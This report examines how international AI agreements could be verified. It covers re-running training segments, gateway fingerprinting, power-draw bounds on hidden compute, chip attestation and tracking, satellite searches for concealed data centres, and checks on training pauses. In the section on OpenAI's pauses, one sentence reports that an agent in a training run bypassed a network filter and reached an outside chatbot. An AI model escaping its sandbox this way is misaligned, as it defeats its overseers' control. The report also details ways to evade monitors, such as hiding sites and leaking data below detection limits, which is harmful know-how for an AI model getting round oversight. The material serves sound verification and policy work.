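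Honest runs of the same training can give slightly different results, so a verifier who re-runs a segment can check that the results match within a tolerance instead of comparing hashes. *SciCheck* compares the difference between the original and re-run results with how much the model changed during the segment. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, has a committee re-run random parts of a job and accept results within a limit set by experiment. Baker and colleagues report that in 2023 tests by Choi and colleagues, the differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of a false transcript. These tests were limited, and a tolerance that works for a small model may not suit a run on 20,000 chips.

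It may become possible to check a finished model's answers by reproducing them exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can do this on Nvidia hardware, without slowing the original work, if the developer records details such as the chip type and the exact model and avoids one class of operations. The result covers inference but not training, which adds many steps in which small differences can accumulate.

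#### Could a false transcript pass?

Researchers found ways to fool the original version of proof of learning, and Shavit acknowledged that nobody had proved any version secure. His task is also harder than that of Jia and colleagues, because a government that wants to hide a forbidden run knows how the real training went and may be willing to use more computing to create a false record than the run itself needed. In *OVIG*, a customer hires a company to do the training and withholds payment if a sampled segment fails. A company that only wants to save money on the job has no reason to use more computing on a false record than honest training would need.

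Verifiers can add tests that take little enough computing to run on the whole transcript. They can require the developer to start training from numbers generated by a public random procedure and to use the data in a random order. They can also test whether each checkpoint fits the data it was just trained on better than other data, as real models tend to. Baker and colleagues consider these strong defences but note that they are based on experience rather than proof, so someone may still find a way round them.

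The random order does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, because the developer cannot commit to data that does not exist yet. This is a serious gap, because developers now use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies both proof of learning and Shavit's transcripts as "requires R&D".

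Re-execution also needs a place where the developer can safely reveal its data and model. Shavit proposed a *trusted cluster*, a set of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and secure the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. The verifier would learn whether a segment passed but would not see the model. This would extend managed access to AI computing, but no two rival governments have built such a cluster.

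Repeating segments cannot reveal hidden work on other chips, but it does help show whether the declaration is complete. A verifier looks for hidden work by subtracting the declared work from everything the chips did, so the result is only as reliable as the figure for declared work, which repeating segments helps to check.

### Recording what crosses the cluster's boundary

A developer that secretly trained a model would eventually want to take the result out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design in June for recording everything that enters or leaves. It works in five steps:

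1. Every data cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway calculates hashes of the data and sends only these to the verifier, through a separate optical fibre.
3. Both sides record the time at which each hash arrives.
4. The developer stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility tests whether the declared work would really have produced that data.

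Each side has reason to suspect the equipment, because the verifier might use it to steal secrets and the developer might alter the hashes. One answer would be a processor that both sides trust, but neither can easily prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues cite Ilhan and colleagues (2026), who surveyed chip manufacturing and concluded that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

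The new design does not need such a processor. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The developer can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that nothing else is being sent, but it cannot change what the verifier receives. The gateway also needs random numbers for some tasks. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

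The verifier needs to challenge only a random sample of the hashes. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however much data the cluster handles. In the worked example, the records would help confirm when the training data arrived and when the finished model left.

Cankaya and colleagues intended the design mainly for clusters that answer customers' requests. They have not built the device, although engineers already use similar components elsewhere. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team.

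The gateway makes it harder to remove the results of hidden work, but it does not directly detect the work. It also relies on physical monitoring to ensure that data has no other way out. Even with that monitoring, it might miss a leak of up to about 40 megabits a second from a cluster of 200,000 processors, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. That rate is a worst case for a cluster that serves customers at full capacity, and it would fall if verifiers could reproduce the model's answers exactly.

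Earlier proposals also used network equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic in a similar way. Scher and Thiergart had looked at equipment that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model needs far more communication between chips than inference does, so such a limit would restrict large training runs while still allowing inference for customers.

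Baker and colleagues describe devices that could reveal hidden work more directly by recording a sample of the data moving between the chips. To record all of this traffic, however, manufacturers would have to redesign components that sit next to the chips or share a package with them.

### How much can a power meter rule out?

Chips use electricity when they calculate, so a meter can show when they were active. In the worked example, 20,000 chips that are active for 90 days use 43.2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues calculate how many of these the declared run explains:

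chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

An H100 can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If 40 per cent is the best utilisation anyone could achieve, the declared run accounts for all 43.2 million chip-hours. But if the verifier thinks a good engineer could reach 50 per cent, the run accounts for only 34.6 million. The remaining 8.6 million chip-hours would be enough for another 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

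An honest developer could therefore come under suspicion just because its software is inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help developers reach the assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation. This might save electricity, but rival governments may not want to share their engineering methods.

A meter also measures how much energy the chips used, which limits how much they can have computed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measure the strength of this limit with *β*, the largest hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, divided by everything the machine could compute at peak speed in the declared number format. At that speed, the 20,000 chips could perform 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half times the declared run.

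The bound assumes that nobody can falsify the meter's readings and that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran and used the declared number format. For everything else, it uses the values that leave the most room for hidden work, even if no real chip could combine them all.

The main uncertainty is how much energy an operation needs. In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100, an operation in a common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The verifier has to accept any reading in this range as honest. The cheapest operation that might be hidden took 0.51 picojoules. When the declared work fills 42 per cent of the machine's capacity, the bound is

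*β* = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The 0.26 represents uncertainty about how much power a chip uses for anything other than calculation. *β* falls at higher utilisation because the declared work leaves the chips less free time, so 1.16 is the worst case. *β* can exceed 1 because a chip performs some simpler operations faster than those in the declared format.

Further information reduces the bound considerably. The last column applies each value to the worked example.

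| What the verifier knows or assumes | *β* | Same share of the 20,000 chips' capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also that hidden work would need as much energy as parts of a real language model | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also that the chips were in constant use and never cold | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

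A verifier with only power readings could not rule out hidden work almost three times as large as the declared run. All the additions together reduce the amount of hidden work that could go undetected to at most about 15 per cent of the declared run, slightly below the EU's threshold.

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure on its own chips how much energy the declared work needs. The range of 1.09 picojoules then shrinks to a small difference between the two sets of hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues assume to be 0.05. If the difference were 0.2, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, *β* would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

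The verifier must also know the clock speed of the developer's chips, since the energy per operation changes with speed and voltage. No reliable way to measure the clock speed from outside is ready to deploy. Without this measurement, re-execution leaves *β* at about 1, so an inspector cannot yet achieve the three lower values in the table.

The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 relies on an assumption about the hidden work, not a measurement. The operations that used the least energy in the tests produced nothing useful, whereas the layers of a real language model needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. It is reasonable to expect useful work to use more energy than useless work, but Kimpson and colleagues measured only two arrangements of one model's layers and do not claim that the 2.53 figure applies to everything.

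The real limit could be lower than 1.16, since that value combines several worst cases, but it cannot be very low. In a direct test on an A100, the verifier would have accepted the power reading even with hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity. The test used a lower declared utilisation than the worked example, but a power meter without the extra checks clearly limits hidden work only weakly.

All these measurements come from the built-in energy counters of single A100s. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for a whole data centre, where many chips share cooling and power supplies, so the FLOP figures in the table only illustrate the scale. Readings from a separate meter on the power supply would also include cooling and other losses, which would widen the uncertainty.

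#### Recognising the kind of work

Power readings may be more useful for detecting what kind of work the chips are doing. Training repeats a cycle of calculations, which produces a pattern in the current. Scher and Thiergart (2025) distinguished two ways to use such patterns. A verifier can run examples of training on its own chips and teach a computer to recognise their patterns, or it can record the pattern of the declared work on the developer's chips and look for anything different.

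*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the second approach with a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The sensor recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, answered requests (inference) or trained a small model. A detector trained only on the idle and inference recordings flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds.

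The sensor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 20,000 chips each had a sensor with the same error rate, there would be about 55,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. A verifier could also require several sensors to agree before it acted.

The method also depends on a clean recording of the declared work. If the recording is wrong or incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms or miss training without warning. In the worked example, such a monitor could help show that training did not begin before the declared date or continue after the 90th day. During the run, when training is the declared activity, it would have to distinguish one training run from another, a harder task that Kimpson's test did not cover.

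### Security features on the chip

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Many processors already have *secure boot*, which lets them start only with approved software, and some can protect data while processing it. A chip can also use a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, which is called *attestation*. Baker and colleagues describe how such chips could issue a certificate linking a finished model to particular code and data. Developers have released a limited version as open-source software.

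If the certificates were trustworthy and complete, a verifier could add up the declared operations without estimating anything from power or heat. All 20,000 chips would have to issue certificates, and the developer would have to be unable to delete any. With a working certificate system, the verifier could also identify which chips trained which model, which a power meter cannot show.

Trusting the certificates is the hard part, because the developer has the chip in its own building and can spend months examining it. As of July 2025, Baker and colleagues thought the security of current and upcoming AI chips was unlikely to be strong enough against a determined government. They cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this type. Companies can fix some of these with new software, but they can't fix faults in the silicon that way.

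Replacing the chips would be expensive. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use, 20,000 new H100s would cost $600 million, and four million would cost $120 billion. Manufacturers may also have to make the chips slower to make them more secure, and customers have little reason to pay for that security. The chips would also pose a political problem, because China would have to trust the American designer of a chip that certifies Chinese training.

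*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that engineers could soon produce basic certificates by building on commercial security features, but that certificates that could withstand a hostile government still need research. It also discusses chips that would start a large run only after several parties approve it. No prototype exists, and designers would still have to decide who gives approval and what happens if one of them doesn't reply.

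Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. They can be simpler, both sides can inspect them, and engineers can add them to existing data centres. But their results are less precise, and Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. The acceptable share will probably shrink as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

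### Asking the people who did the work

The equipment for most of these checks may take years to develop, but inspectors could interview staff much sooner. Baker and colleagues list six main layers of verification: chip security, network devices, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Large runs involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

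Interviews could reveal a violation even if the staff being interviewed were unaware of it. If the notice declares a run of 90 days on 20,000 chips, a technician who remembers installing 25,000 could contradict it without knowing what the chips were for. Interviewers could agree in advance on a narrow set of questions so that staff would not have to disclose commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office under the verifier's control, whether or not they have anything to report, to protect those who want to say more.

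It is unclear how well this would work. A government could limit a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Developers may also need fewer engineers as AI systems take over more of the work, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to ask.

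## Could undeclared computing power be found?

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared data centre by checking the ones they already know about. They can instead follow every AI chip from the factory to the data centre and look for gaps in the records, or search for the building itself.

### Following chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips are very hard to make in secret. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that there are therefore few enough factories for inspectors to track every new chip through testing, packaging and installation. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for such chips will probably remain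 infeasible for some years.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a register of chip locations, similar to the directory Shavit proposed. The parties would first need a baseline to cover the chips already in use.

The best public substitute for a baseline comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had matched only about 15 per cent of the total, or roughly 3 million chips, to specific buildings.

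The 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the traced capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

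Epoch AI does not follow individual chips, so an untraced chip is not evidence of a hidden site. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it starts from total sales and divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. For example, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using analysts' figures to split that half among them. If a small cloud company buys 2,000 chips without announcing it, those chips are counted under "Other", even if the supplier knows exactly where they went.

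A traced chip may not be where people think it is. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China, so some chips it attributes to companies elsewhere may be in China. It also records who owns a chip, not who uses it, and most leading AI developers rent their chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, since a million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

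### Checking where a chip is

Someone has to check that a registered chip stays at its registered location. One method is to send the chip a message from a computer at a known location and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it.

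Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such checks relatively straightforward. But they warn that current chips are probably not secure enough to stop an owner from defeating the checks by tampering with the chip.

In early December 2026, no American law required location checks, but Congress was close to passing one. Its leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

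In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing.

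The Chip Security Act might not lead to electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, under which periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count as a security mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move chips back before the auditors arrive. The text also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to record every exported chip's location and user.

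A June version from the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the department a year after enactment to impose the basic requirement. It covers only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one, so it would not help an inspector check a developer in Texas.

Nvidia has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate a chip's location. Customers could choose whether to install it when it launched, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that smugglers could decline. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips, perhaps 1 per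 cent of the world's stock. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery but did not say how it would punish a customer that refused. Nvidia is independent of the data centre's owner, but it wants to keep selling chips to that owner.

### What a search could reveal

If the records have gaps, inspectors have to look for buildings. The next table uses the four sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten examined. Its training times assume H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

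| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Visible cooling | Other users with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | 3 days | Large arrays of cooling equipment | Very large factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, large university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel or hospital | Hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores |
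| 100 | 100 kW | 8 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of American businesses |

Public sources already reveal a lot about the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 megawatts of power for its computers. The estimate draws on satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings. But Google did not try to hide the site, and American filings are unusually easy to read.

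Cooling equipment is still conspicuous at a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore worth examining more closely, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Infrared images may help show whether a site is in use, because chips that run day and night keep the temperature fairly steady.

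From above, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a small hospital, and one with 100 has no distinctive features. Electricity records are ambiguous too, because a steady load of ten megawatts stands out to a power company but could come from a paper mill. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

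Small sites also need fewer permits and workers, so inspectors have less paperwork to examine and fewer potential informants. A country can search satellite images of its rival without permission, but it needs access to the rival's airspace to send aircraft and help from the rival's power companies to read electricity records.

#### Four misses below ten megawatts

The claim that satellites can find sites above ten megawatts comes largely from one piece of open research. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to identify which buildings are data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

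Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Their account does not give a false-alarm rate, which matters just as much in a search. If the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary buildings, inspectors would have 100 needless visits to make. The program also has to be given an image of the right building. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers warn that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

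#### If the owner hides the site

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. An owner could generate its own electricity, which would keep the site out of the power company's records, or put the chips underground. Vibration sensors can detect underground fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. The owner could also dampen the vibrations. Intercepting internet traffic would probably reveal little, because the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster.

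Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They describe the effects of concealment as very uncertain and did not study them in depth. If they are right, a government could hide enough chips to exceed the EU's training compute threshold within a month.

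### Smaller sites and a moving threshold

Inspectors will probably need to find smaller sites over time, partly because chips are improving. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, which would more than quadruple its computing capacity while increasing its power by two-thirds. At that efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 megawatts, and Clymer's program missed every site in its sample below ten megawatts.

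Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how fast this is happening, but even a moderate rate would matter. If a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves every year, 6,250 would be enough after four years. An agreement that kept its original threshold would then miss smaller sites that had enough chips, and one that lowered it would require inspectors to find much smaller buildings. One of the eight proposals would already monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s, far too few to spot from above.

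A developer can also spread one training run over many sites. This is difficult because the chips normally exchange updates many times a second, and long cables slow these exchanges. The DiLoCo technique lets each site train separately for longer before the results are combined. By early 2025, researchers had used it to train a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That was much smaller than the leading models. But Google had already trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, and Microsoft had signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its own. Reinforcement learning needs less communication between sites, so it may be easier to spread out.

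In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that takes account of this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers" that share work. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

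No satellite could find a breach of that size, so officials will have to rely on records. Under the rule, suppliers should keep evidence of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, it needs permission, even for chips it has already installed. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. With both figures, an inspector could check whether a site used more electricity than its declared chips needed.

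Splitting a project also gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. If a developer divides 100,000 chips among 100 sites, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors will find at least one site more than 99 per cent of the time. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others.

### Could a whole programme stay hidden?

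A hidden site is useful only as part of a larger programme, which has to buy equipment, employ engineers and use the finished model. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Connecting secret sites would also require laying cables, which is conspicuous construction work.

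Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so records from the companies that supply them could reveal a hidden site. They think whistleblowers and chip records could expose training even when a developer splits it across small clusters. A company might also lie about the purpose of a training run. They suggest inspectors should be suspicious if a big AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

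The best evidence that purchases leave traces comes from smuggling. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year on suspicion of diverting chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

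But the same case shows that investigators can identify a buyer without being able to prove where the chips are. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips it deployed. American authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached China through intermediaries. If so, many got past the checks before anyone traced them. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out the smugglers who were never detected.

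Informants could help find undeclared computing power. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The senator who introduced it cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. That amount would buy about 3,300 H100s at $30,000 a chip.

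There is much less evidence that a programme could not hide its staff or its results. The developers that listed hundreds of contributors had no reason to keep their teams small, and outsiders may not notice a model that only its developer uses.

Smugglers depend on foreign sellers, banks and landlords, any of whom may keep records or talk. A government that used chips from its own factories could avoid most of these outsiders. It could also threaten to imprison engineers who talk, and that threat may outweigh the offer of a share of an American fine.

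## How could a deployment change or a training pause be checked?

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in 2026 that they had stopped or postponed some training. By early December, no outside body appeared to have confirmed any of these pauses, and nobody had shown any of them to be false.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | 28 August for the largest run |
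| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for software developers | 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects and existing products | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week August pause on the 18th, after the Hugging Face attack. The post describes the pause in the past tense, so outsiders probably learned of it too late to monitor it. OpenAI restarted the largest run ten days later, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

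The September pause began on the 20th, after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that customers' services were unaffected and that OpenAI would not restart that run. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an OpenAI statement that gives 1 October as the date training resumed. OpenAI disclosed the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research had published a review of security weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which did not address whether training had stopped.

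Anthropic also suspended some training during the summer, and 千龙网 gives no restart date. In November, it postponed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the full internal deployment of one model and suspended public releases of new frontier models. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

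The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something. The company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, he writes, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That risk gives the disclosure some value as evidence, though not much. Many employees would also know if training had secretly continued.

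The motive for a pause is harder to check than the pause itself. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quotes online commenters who wondered whether companies might use safety to explain a training run that was going badly. If so, the explanation would be false, but a monitor at the data centre could confirm only that training had paused.

### What would verify a pause?

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips in the earlier example announces a 60-day pause. Its notice has to define what will stop. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, so training a model only for internal use would not have broken it. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a government-ordered pause on improving frontier models, would cover internal models too, but a monitor would then have to measure improvement.

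Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested measuring how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the prediction error on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. But developers use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its prediction error. A ban on all training runs above a certain size would be much easier to verify.

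The notice should also list every cluster that the developer owns or rents, because the developer could otherwise move the work to an unlisted one. Inspectors could then switch off the listed chips and seal the power supply. This is the simplest arrangement to check, but it is expensive. If 20,000 chips would otherwise rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 60 days would cost about $58 million.

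Future chips might be designed so that they can be switched off remotely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits that stop working unless they keep receiving signed licences. Each licence is tied to a fresh random number from the chip, so an owner cannot reuse an old one. In the paper's example, each protected part of the chip needs two licences a day, so the issuer could stop a cluster quickly by not renewing them.

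Most developers would prefer to keep their chips earning money from inference. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training depends on fast links between chips, so inspectors could unplug the fastest cables between servers and seal the sockets. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits into the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s, so each server could still answer customers by itself. But together the 20,000 chips would be of little use for training a large model.

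The developer could also give the monitor a hash of its newest checkpoint on the first day of the pause. When training resumes, the monitor re-runs the opening segment to confirm that training restarted from that checkpoint. The official run would then gain nothing from secret work done during the pause, though the developer could still keep the result as a separate model.

Visiting inspectors may be too slow to check a short pause. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Inspection and judgement take 24 days in the Vienna example, so the finding would have come about two weeks after the restart. Resident monitors, like the Americans at Votkinsk, could check the seals every day. They would also need notice before a restart, because a developer can resume from a checkpoint within hours. OpenAI's public announcement came 22 days after its restart.

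The notice could include evidence that it is safe to resume. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, a company that finds dangerous capabilities in a model pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who also pause related work. They resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. Anthropic, by contrast, will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress.

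A pause between countries would need the same elements on a larger scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train only in audited clusters.

### Why busy chips prove little

A satellite may show a data centre's cooling equipment running during a training pause even if the developer has kept its word. The developer may be using the chips to serve customers, or to test or monitor existing models. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, so a company that pauses to improve safety may even use its chips more. An idle data centre would not prove that training had paused, because the developer may have moved the work elsewhere.

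A monitor would learn more from knowing whether the chips were training a model or running one. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a chip's arithmetic units work at less than 10 per cent of capacity while a language model writes an answer. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. At 5 per cent, the 20,000 chips would need 116 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, compared with 15 days at 40 per cent. A trustworthy meter of how heavily the arithmetic units are used could therefore limit hidden training without revealing what the chips were calculating.

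In practice, the contrast between training and inference is less clear. Reading a long prompt takes far more arithmetic than writing the reply, so genuine inference can also keep the arithmetic units busy. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing consists of the model attempting tasks, which resembles the computing used to answer customers. A pause in reinforcement learning is therefore probably harder to verify than a pause in pretraining.

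### Five kinds of deployment change

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that restrictions on training do nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Governments would have to control the use of such a model. Some changes in use are much more visible from outside than others.

| Change | What outsiders can see | What would check the rest |
|---|---|---|
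| Public release | The model's answers | Tests by anyone with an account |
| Internal use | Usually nothing | Access records and evaluators on site |
| A new model under an old name | Answers that may differ | Statistical tests and recomputed answers |
| Removal | The end of the public service | Records of remaining copies and what still runs |
| Changed safeguards | Which requests the service refuses | Repeated test requests |

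A product's name is weak evidence of which model it runs. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from the version numbers whether OpenAI trained a new model or altered the old one.

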